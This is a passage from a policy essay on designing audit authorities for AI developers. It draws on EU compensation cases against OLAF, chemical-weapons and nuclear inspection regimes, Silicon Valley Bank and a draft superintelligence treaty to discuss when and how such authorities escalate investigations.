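In the EU, a party may be able to claim damages if an authority has acted unlawfully. Yves Franchet was director-general of Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, and Daniel Byk was a director there. After internal audits found possible financial irregularities, the EU's anti-fraud office, OLAF, sent files implicating both men to prosecutors and courts in Luxembourg and France without telling either man. It also publicly described them as guilty of crimes, including through leaks to the press.

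In 2008 the Court of First Instance of the European Communities awarded the two men €56,000 for the harm to their honor and professional reputation and for their feelings of injustice and frustration (*Judgment of the Court of First Instance in Case T-48/05*). Courthouse News' *EU Anti-Fraud Body To Pay For Botched Probe* reports that this was the total for both men. The court based the award on how OLAF and the Commission had behaved, without considering whether the allegations were true. OLAF had denied the men their rights of defense, and both institutions had breached the presumption of innocence.

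The court accepted that institutions may inform the public about an ongoing investigation, as long as they use discretion and reserve. OLAF's own legal officer, White, explains in *The Judgment of the Court of First Instance* that the court found a Commission press release of July 2003 had broken the presumption of innocence, but OLAF's director-general had not broken it by naming the two men before a committee of the European Parliament. OLAF had also failed to consult its supervisory committee before sending the files. The Commission did not appeal.

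The same office lost a similar case in October 2025. The EU's General Court awarded a Greek scientist €50,000 over an OLAF press release containing her personal information, according to Latham & Watkins' *GCEU Awards €50,000 in Non‑Material Damages for Unlawful OLAF Data Disclosure* (2025). The release let any reader identify her and damaged her career, MLex's *Greek scientist wins damages in privacy case at EU’s General Court* (2025) reports. An AI authority that describes a case without naming the developer runs a comparable risk.

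These awards offer little to an AI developer. They went to individuals for personal distress and lost reputation, and €56,000 is tiny compared with the hundreds of millions a developer could lose. A developer claiming financial losses would have to show that the authority's misconduct caused them. If the authority follows every rule but its suspicion turns out to be wrong, Franchet and Byk's case gives the developer no basis for a claim.

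### Penalties for abusive accusations

Sometimes the accuser is at fault. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets one member request a challenge inspection of another. *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2019) describes how the convention's Executive Council, made up of 41 member states, must review the inspectors' final report and address any concern about compliance. If the Council finds that the accuser abused its right to request an inspection, it must also examine whether the accuser should pay any of the costs.

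The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, has harsher penalties. If its council rejects or stops an inspection because the request was frivolous or abusive, it can charge the accuser for the preparations. It can also suspend the accuser's right to request inspections or to sit on the council.

Having to pay for an inspection would hardly discourage a government that expected to gain from humiliating a rival. Losing the right to request inspections is a more serious threat. But states may protect their friends. Trapp notes that the chemical weapons council normally needs the support of two thirds of all its members to decide a matter of substance, so an accuser could escape a finding of abuse if just over a third refused to support it.

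A penalty should also distinguish between dishonest accusers and mistaken ones. An honest accuser using the original trigger would be wrong 54% of the time, so one false accusation is almost no evidence of motive. An honest accuser would be wrong five times in a row about 5% of the time, and ten times in a row about 0.2%, which would justify a closer look. The United States was wrong about both the Yinhe and Kumchang-ri, and a rule that punished error alone would have penalized it for suspicions its officials seem to have held sincerely.

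The accuser in an AI audit may be a rival company, a customer or an employee. A company that knowingly makes a false complaint could reasonably be charged for the audit. Employees need more protection, because even a small risk of a large bill could keep them from reporting a real danger. Any penalty for an employee should require proof that they knew the claim was false.

### Does compensation discourage escalation?

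Compensation could make the authority too cautious. If the authority had to repay cleared parties from its own budget, the original trigger would cost it $404 million in the example. The stricter trigger leads to only 29 clearances and would cost about $57 million. An authority short of money would be tempted to switch, even though the stricter trigger would miss 60 more violators and each clearance would reassure observers less.

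A common fund removes this temptation. All audited parties would pay into it, and the authority's budget would be the same whichever trigger it chose. The fund should pay without requiring proof that the authority was at fault. Otherwise, each payment would amount to an admission of error, giving officials another reason to defend a weak case instead of closing it.

Even a fund can delay closure if it pays out only when a case ends, because a slow authority can then keep a party waiting indefinitely for its money. The fund could instead start paying once an audit passes its deadline and recover the money if the authority later finds a violation.

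A fund also makes carelessness cheaper for the authority, since others pay for its false alarms. One answer is to keep damages for misconduct out of the fund and charge them to the authority. It would pay for leaks, premature accusations and ignored procedures, as in Franchet and Byk's case, but not for an honest suspicion that turned out to be wrong. The amounts would have to be larger than in the EU cases to change behavior. White expected the 2008 judgment to lead to changes in OLAF's procedures, yet the office later issued the press release about the Greek scientist.

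With eight leading developers in the industry, a fund's expenses would be very uneven. It would pay for one clearance every two or three rounds of audits on average, but two clearances in the same round would cost $4 million when the eight developers had contributed only about $800,000 between them. A government would have to lend the fund money in bad years or guarantee its payments.

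## Keeping the authority willing to escalate

A common fund keeps false alarms from draining the authority's budget, but officials may still hold back from escalating because they fear bad headlines, an angry government or a deep audit that finds nothing. Since holding back is sometimes right, a designer needs a way to tell when an escalation is worth the risk.

An authority should escalate when the expected gain from catching a violator exceeds the expected harm to an innocent party:

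p × B > (1 − p) × C

Here p is the chance that the party is in violation, B is the benefit of catching a violation, and C is the cost of a false alarm. The rule amounts to escalating whenever p is above C / (B + C). If B is 10 and C is 2, the threshold is about 17%.

With the original trigger, the authority escalates against 160 violators and 190 innocent parties. Those escalations are worthwhile as a group if B is at least about 1.2 times C (190/160). In the middle estimate for the hypothetical developer, a false alarm costs $168 million, leaving out what new investors gain. Catching a violator would then have to be worth about $200 million, or $222 million if the deep audit finds only 90% of violations. A model that helps terrorists build a weapon could easily do that much harm, unlike a missing document.

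### How reluctance can feed itself

The damage from a false alarm depends partly on the authority's habits. As with the stricter trigger, a false alarm does more damage when observers know that the authority acts only on strong evidence.

Suppose an authority has 100 strong suspicions, where 80% of the parties are violators, and 100 weak ones, where 20% are. Catching a violation is worth 10. A false alarm does harm equal to 4 times the probability observers assign to an escalated party being guilty. Observers know which kinds of case the authority pursues, but they can't tell whether a particular case is strong or weak. The table shows the results.

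| | Authority escalates both kinds | Authority escalates only strong cases |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that an escalated party is guilty | 50% | 80% |
| Cost of a false alarm | 2 | 3.2 |
| Expected benefit of escalating a weak case | 2 | 2 |
| Expected cost of escalating a weak case | 1.6 | 2.56 |
| Violators caught | 100 | 80 |
| False alarms | 100 | 20 |
| Total benefit minus total cost | 800 | 736 |

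An authority that already escalates both weak and strong cases has a reason to continue, because escalating a weak case has a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1.6. An authority that escalates only strong cases also has a reason to continue, because escalating a weak case would cost it 2.56, which is more than the benefit. Both calculate correctly, but the second authority misses 20 more violators and does less good overall.

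To break the habit, the reluctant authority has to escalate weak cases at a net loss until observers notice. While observers still believe that 80% of escalated parties are guilty, each weak case does 0.56 more harm than good. Once their belief falls to 50%, each pair of one strong and one weak case is worth 0.64 more than before, partly because false alarms in strong cases also do less harm. If observers take three years to notice, the authority needs slightly less than three more to make up its losses, so an official who expects to leave office before then has little reason to start.

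The authority has to escalate about 41% of its weak cases before observers' belief drops to 62.5%, the level at which escalating a weak case breaks even.

Both outcomes are possible only if catching a violation is worth between 8 and 12.8. Below that range, weak cases are never worth escalating, and above it they always are. Officials may undervalue a catch because the public gets most of the benefit while they take the blame for a false alarm. If they count only 60% of a benefit of 10, they value the catch at 6 and will leave weak cases alone whatever observers believe.

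The example also assumes that observers react more strongly to an 80% chance of guilt than to a 50% chance. If every customer cancels once the chance reaches 20%, as in some earlier examples, a false alarm does the same damage at 50% as at 80%, and the authority's reluctance to escalate doesn't reinforce itself.

### Special inspections in Romania, North Korea and Syria

The IAEA had attempted only two special inspections by November 2010, according to the Belfer Center's *The Case for an Immediate IAEA Special Inspection in Syria*. Olli Heinonen, who wrote it, had been the IAEA's chief inspector until that summer. He explains that the IAEA's Board strengthened its inspection rules after the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons program, but decided that special inspections should take place "in rare occasions only". He thinks the Board meant that the need would seldom arise, but that some people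 took it to mean that the IAEA never had to use them.

In the first case, in May 1992, Romania asked the IAEA to look into unreported plutonium experiments under Nicolae Ceaușescu, the dictator overthrown in 1989. The IAEA's head reported the results that September, and the affair made no headlines. The new government was exposing its predecessor's conduct, so it had little to lose.

In the second case, in 1993, North Korea refused. According to *The IAEA Should Call for a Special Inspection in Syria* (Acton, Fitzpatrick and Goldschmidt, 2009), the crisis that followed left the IAEA hesitant to ask again, even in cases that clearly deserved it. Goldschmidt was in a position to know because he had run the IAEA's safeguards department.

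The test case was Syria, where Israel bombed a building in September 2007 that was probably an unfinished nuclear reactor. IAEA inspectors found uranium particles there that did not match anything Syria had declared, and the IAEA wanted to see three other sites. Syria kept refusing, which broke no obligation because the IAEA had asked only for voluntary access. Acton and colleagues urged the IAEA to make a binding request, and Heinonen did the same the following year. The IAEA did not make one, but its Board still found Syria in breach in June 2011.

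This history fits the idea of self-sustaining reluctance only loosely. In the worked example, an authority holds back because false alarms are harmful, but the IAEA had good grounds for suspecting North Korea. The harm came because North Korea had something to hide, refused to comply, and started a crisis.

That kind of cost can deter an authority from escalating even strong cases. Suppose half of all violators refuse, and each refusal yields no evidence and causes a crisis that costs 4. The average benefit of escalating against a violator then falls from 10 to 3, and weak cases are no longer worth escalating, even for an authority that escalates both weak and strong cases. If a crisis costs 10, the average benefit is zero, and strong cases aren't worth escalating either.

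Acton and colleagues argued that a refused special inspection would still have been useful, because it would have given the Board sufficient grounds to find Syria in breach. The IAEA's head at the time had said that countries, like people, are innocent until proven guilty. Acton and colleagues replied that a state can block the IAEA by denying access, whereas a suspect cannot stop a police investigation by declining to take part. To keep a crisis small, they suggested that the Board could report Syria to the UN Security Council for information only, and that the Council could promise no sanctions if Syria cooperated, even if the building had been a reactor.

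The count is also low partly because the IAEA had other ways to get answers. South Korea and Libya had both failed to report nuclear activities, but both gave inspectors all the access they requested. *Proliferation Alert!* (Findlay 2015) reviews eight cases of possible or proven breaches and observes that none followed the path laid out in the IAEA's statute. The Board reached its 2025 finding against Iran through years of ordinary inquiries and reports.

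### The inspection that nobody has requested

A challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention is a stronger tool, because a member can request one at any site, declared or not, over a "concern" that the host is breaking the rules. OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirms that no member had requested one since the convention entered into force in 1997. Members had not requested the convention's formal investigation of alleged chemical attacks either, and had instead asked the OPCW for improvised missions, including in Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Germany, Ukraine and Britain.

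The disputes of 2026 have followed the same pattern. In March, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden formally requested clarification, a milder step under the convention. Russia responded eight days later, according to OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026). In November the OPCW's head said that some members had sought clarification about Sudan, and that the organization had offered Sudan technical help investigating reports of chemical weapons there. *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026), an account of the speech by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, adds that The Washington Post had described a secret chlorine stockpile, bomb tests and a list of targets.

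Sudan may be being harmed by the suspicion even without an inspection. It will lose its seat on the organization's Executive Council in May 2027, which allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan Over Chemical Weapons* (2026) presents as a setback. But Rwanda is losing its seat at the same time, so the change may be ordinary rotation.

Syria shows that chemical weapons can stay hidden while challenge inspections go unused. It joined the convention in 2013 and gave up the weapons it had declared, but President Bashar al-Assad's forces kept using chemical weapons. In May 2026, with a new government in power, inspectors found undeclared munitions, including rockets of the type used in the 2013 attack on Ghouta, near Damascus (Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026)). Masterson, in *Reinforcing the Global Norm Against Chemical Weapons Use*,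 suggested in 2021 that the lack of any precedent for a challenge inspection may have led Assad to expect little penalty, though this is a guess about his reasoning. A challenge inspection also might not have found the rockets, because the accuser has to name a site and Syria was already keeping inspectors away from two other sites.

### Why states hold back

Reluctance to accuse another state in public does little to explain why states don't request challenge inspections. The UK government's *Statement to the 110th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, from October 2025, accuses Russia of "growing and brazen violations" in Ukraine and cites more than 10,000 breaches reported by Ukraine. By 2002, the United States had repeatedly accused Iran, and Cuba had accused the United States. None of the three accusers requested a challenge inspection, so the obstacle must lie in the inspection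 itself or in what might follow.

*The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) gives the best account of those obstacles. It reports the discussions of a 2002 workshop of 28 experts from eight countries, who thought inspectors were unlikely to find a "smoking gun". The host can delay access for up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country, and the inspection then lasts at most 84 hours unless the host agrees to more. Inspectors may search trucks leaving the site but not private cars, so employees could take incriminating papers out in their own cars.

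An accuser has to expect that a guilty state may pass an inspection. Suppose the accuser is 80% sure of a violation and an inspection would catch 40% of violators. After a clean result, the accuser should still be about 71% sure, but the accused state would announce that international inspectors had cleared it.

The need to protect intelligence is a further obstacle. The convention allows the accuser to make a vague request and keep its sources secret, but inspectors need precise information to know where to look. Council members pass what they hear to their governments, so workshop participants expected secrets to leak. An accuser could avoid this by relying on press reports and commercial satellite images, though these rarely show what is inside a building.

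An accused state may also demand an inspection in return, and even a country that has complied would rather not have foreigners walking around its military bases. The money for an inspection would have to come from the budget for routine ones.

In Russia's case, another explanation is more convincing than any of these. The alleged attacks took place in Ukraine, which can invite experts to collect samples at the front. An inspection inside Russia would be much harder to arrange and might add little to the evidence.

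Disuse has made this worse. By 2002, inspectors had carried out hundreds of routine inspections but no challenge inspections, and the workshop concluded that challenge inspections could no longer be considered a normal part of the system. Many states would see a request made without private talks first as a "slap in the face", but such talks give a violator time to remove evidence. The experts agreed that one or two challenge inspections a year would be healthy, but they expected many members to oppose making them easier to request.

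The practical arrangements for inspections have also deteriorated. As of May 2025, 51 of the OPCW's 193 members had not named an airport or other point of entry for inspectors, and 107 had not said which radio frequencies inspectors could use. The OPCW warned that such gaps could seriously delay an inspection. A government that doubts whether inspectors could arrive in time has another reason not to request them.

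Reluctance seems to reinforce itself here in several ways. Observers' belief in guilt is one, but probably not the most important. Fear of an inconclusive result and the availability of milder tools fit the record better, because they explain why states that openly accuse each other still don't ask for an inspection.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Escalation can also be slow for reasons that have little to do with stigma. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, when depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The Federal Reserve reviewed its own supervision and reported the following month that supervisors had noticed many of the bank's weaknesses but had not made sure it fixed them quickly enough. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks.

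The review blamed the Federal Reserve for relaxing its rules for banks of that size. It also blamed the bank's rapid growth, which moved the bank from one supervisory team to another and delayed its assessment, and a policy change that led staff to think they needed more evidence before acting, which slowed some decisions and prevented others.

Supervisors keep such findings confidential, and fear of alarming depositors was not among the review's main explanations. An authority that demands near certainty before it acts will miss violators even if its escalations stay confidential. Its staff apply the decision rule with a high threshold, without considering the harm a missed violation would do.

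A deadline might have fixed this problem, though secrecy and random audits would not have. For example, the supervisor could be required to escalate any finding still open after 90 days or explain in writing why not.

### A challenge inspection for AI

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty that borrows the challenge inspection from the Chemical Weapons Convention. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt progress toward AI much smarter than people. Their treaty would limit the computing power used to train a model and require members to move all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored buildings. A member with "credible information" about dangerous AI work could request an inspection of a suspected site.

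Several of the draft's terms would make a guilty party less likely to pass an inspection. The host would have to grant access within 24 hours of the decision to inspect. In the meantime, officials could watch the site and search any people or vehicles leaving it. The treaty would allow up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, so one request need not look unusual. Inspectors would already be present for medium-sized training runs, which could settle many doubts before anyone had to make an accusation.

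The approval rule could undo much of this. An inspection would need the consensus of an Executive Council that starts with two members, the United States and China. The draft does not exclude a suspected state from the decision, so either country could veto an inspection of itself. The suspect would also learn of the accusation before the 24 hours began. Even a day's warning is plenty of time to delete files, though it is little time to move thousands of chips.

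The consequences of an accusation would also be severe. The draft lets other members take "Protective Actions", which may include sabotage and military strikes, as a last resort if there is credible evidence that a state is trying to build superintelligence. An innocent state that hesitated to admit inspectors could look guilty. A cautious government might therefore put off requesting an inspection until it was almost certain of a violation, and observers would learn to treat every request as a sign of near certainty.

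The simplest repair is to reverse the vote, so that an inspection goes ahead unless the Council agrees to stop it. Because the Council has two members, the accuser could always insist on an inspection, and the limit of 20 inspections a year would protect the other side from harassment. The draft also lets both sides approve the inspectors. This works if they agree on a list in advance, as the draft seems to intend, but a state that could strike names off after a request would have a second veto.

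### Votes that block and votes that approve

The Chemical Weapons Convention already works by a blocking vote. Its council can stop a challenge inspection only if at least 31 of its 41 members (three quarters) vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. The accuser and the accused cannot vote, so in effect they count as votes for inspection. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 of the council's 51 members vote for it, and the council has 96 hours to decide.

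The difference matters most when many governments would rather not take sides. Suppose 12 members of the chemical weapons council want an inspection, 12 want to stop it, and the other 17 abstain or fail to get instructions in time. The inspection goes ahead. If the test-ban council split in about the same proportions, with 15 in favor, 15 against and 21 abstaining, the inspection would not go ahead. A government friendly to the accused can therefore help it by staying silent under the test-ban rule, but not under the chemical weapons rule.

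A blocking vote is not enough on its own. The Chemical Weapons Convention has had one since 1997, but it has never been used because states give up before making a request. The test-ban treaty is still not in force, so there is no record to compare. A blocking vote is still worth having in an AI agreement because an approval vote could defeat the first serious request, but other measures are needed to get that request made.

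### Evaluators who need an invitation

Private evaluators and some government institutes can examine AI models only because the developer gives them access. An evaluator who presses too hard may not be invited back, and would then lose the chance to find problems in later models.

In the worked example, suppose each escalation carries a 50% chance of losing future access worth 5. This lowers the expected value of every escalation by 2.5. Strong cases are still easily worth escalating, but weak ones are not, even for an evaluator that has been escalating both. Evaluators who think this way would follow up only their strongest suspicions, and outsiders would come to treat any request for extra access as bad news.

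It is hard to tell whether evaluators hold back, because requests they never make aren't recorded. A contract could help by entitling the evaluator to a set number of follow-up requests per model, with no reason required. The developer would then have agreed to the escalation before anyone suspected a problem. The evaluator could also record the requests it considered and dropped, for an outside reviewer to read later.

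The EU's AI Office is in a stronger position, because a provider that refuses access risks a fine. The office still depends on developers' goodwill for informal talks, so it may have some reason to avoid confrontation.

### Automatic triggers

An authority can commit in advance to escalate whenever a test score crosses a set threshold or an incident reaches a set size. No official then has to defend the decision, and the developer can't plausibly say that the authority singled it out.

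Findlay argues that the IAEA's process for deciding whether a state has broken its obligations should not be automatic, because every case so far has been different and the hardest ones are suspicious but not conclusive. That argument doesn't rule out opening deep audits automatically, since an authority can still use judgment about what it finds.

A developer that knows exactly what sets off an automatic trigger can train its models to stay just short of it, so the authority should keep some of the tests secret. The authority also needs to be able to act on dangers that no trigger anticipates, but observers can take these discretionary escalations as strong evidence of a violation. Suppose the trigger accounts for 350 escalations and officials order 20 more when they are 80% sure of a violation. If observers can tell which are which, each of the 20 parties faces 80% suspicion. If they can't,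 all 370 face about 48%, up from 46% with the trigger alone. The authority should therefore use the same procedure for both kinds of escalation and not reveal how a case began.

### Early and regular use

If a new authority escalates some weak cases in its first year, before it has established habits, observers will treat escalation as weak evidence of a problem from the start. The authority then avoids the losses of having to change their minds later. Random audits and neutral procedures serve the same purpose.

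Tucker's workshop warned that a badly run first challenge inspection could damage the whole convention. That risk is a reason to practice, but it is also an excuse to keep waiting. A cooperative party is a good first case, as Romania was. Syria's new government is now helping inspectors deal with Assad's weapons. Koblentz (2026), in *Chemical Security Is National Security*, credits the government with important progress, although the United States has stopped funding this kind of work. But the authority also needs a few early uninvited inspections, because observers learn nothing about what one means if every early case is an invitation.

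Drills are a weaker substitute. Masterson proposes a mock challenge inspection every year, to show potential violators that the organization is ready. At least eight countries had run their own trials by 2002, and the organization held a mock inspection at a chemical plant in Bangkok in 2011. These exercises taught inspectors useful skills, but no real request followed. An AI authority should practice too, since its staff will be new to the work, but it shouldn't expect practice to make escalation seem normal.

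### Separating escalation from publicity

Officials who decide whether to escalate should not also decide whether to tell the public. If one person makes both decisions, the prospect of a bad news story will affect whether the audit takes place. A separate office can apply publicity rules that the authority adopted in advance.

Partial confidentiality can be enough to end the trap. In the worked example, the reluctant authority avoids weak cases because a false alarm costs 3.2. If an escalation has only a 60% chance of becoming public, the expected cost of a false alarm falls to 1.92, and the expected cost of escalating a weak case falls from 2.56 to about 1.5. That is less than the benefit of 2, so the authority has a reason to escalate weak cases even though observers still think the worst of anyone it escalates against. The authority switches once the chance of publicity drops below about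 78%, so keeping a quarter of its escalations confidential until they end would be just enough.

This reduces only the costs that come from publicity. It would not have helped the supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank, or the IAEA with North Korea, which knew about the request and refused it.

### Publishing totals

The yearly totals suggested earlier can also show observers that an authority has changed its habits. Suppose an authority has begun to escalate both kinds of case and reports that five of the first ten parties it escalated were violators. If it were still pursuing only strong suspicions, it would find five or fewer violators about 3% of the time, so observers have good reason to lower their estimate. But with eight leading developers and the original trigger, ten escalations would take about 14 rounds of audits. An AI authority would need to pool its figures with other authorities'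 or explain its habits in words until it has enough cases.

The totals should include cases where the authority had grounds to escalate and chose not to. Findlay urges the IAEA to publish its annual report on how well states meet their safeguards obligations, because general assessments have hidden some states' poor records. A count of declined escalations would similarly expose the authority's record. If triggers fired 40 times in a year and the authority escalated twice, legislators could ask why it didn't escalate the other 38 times.
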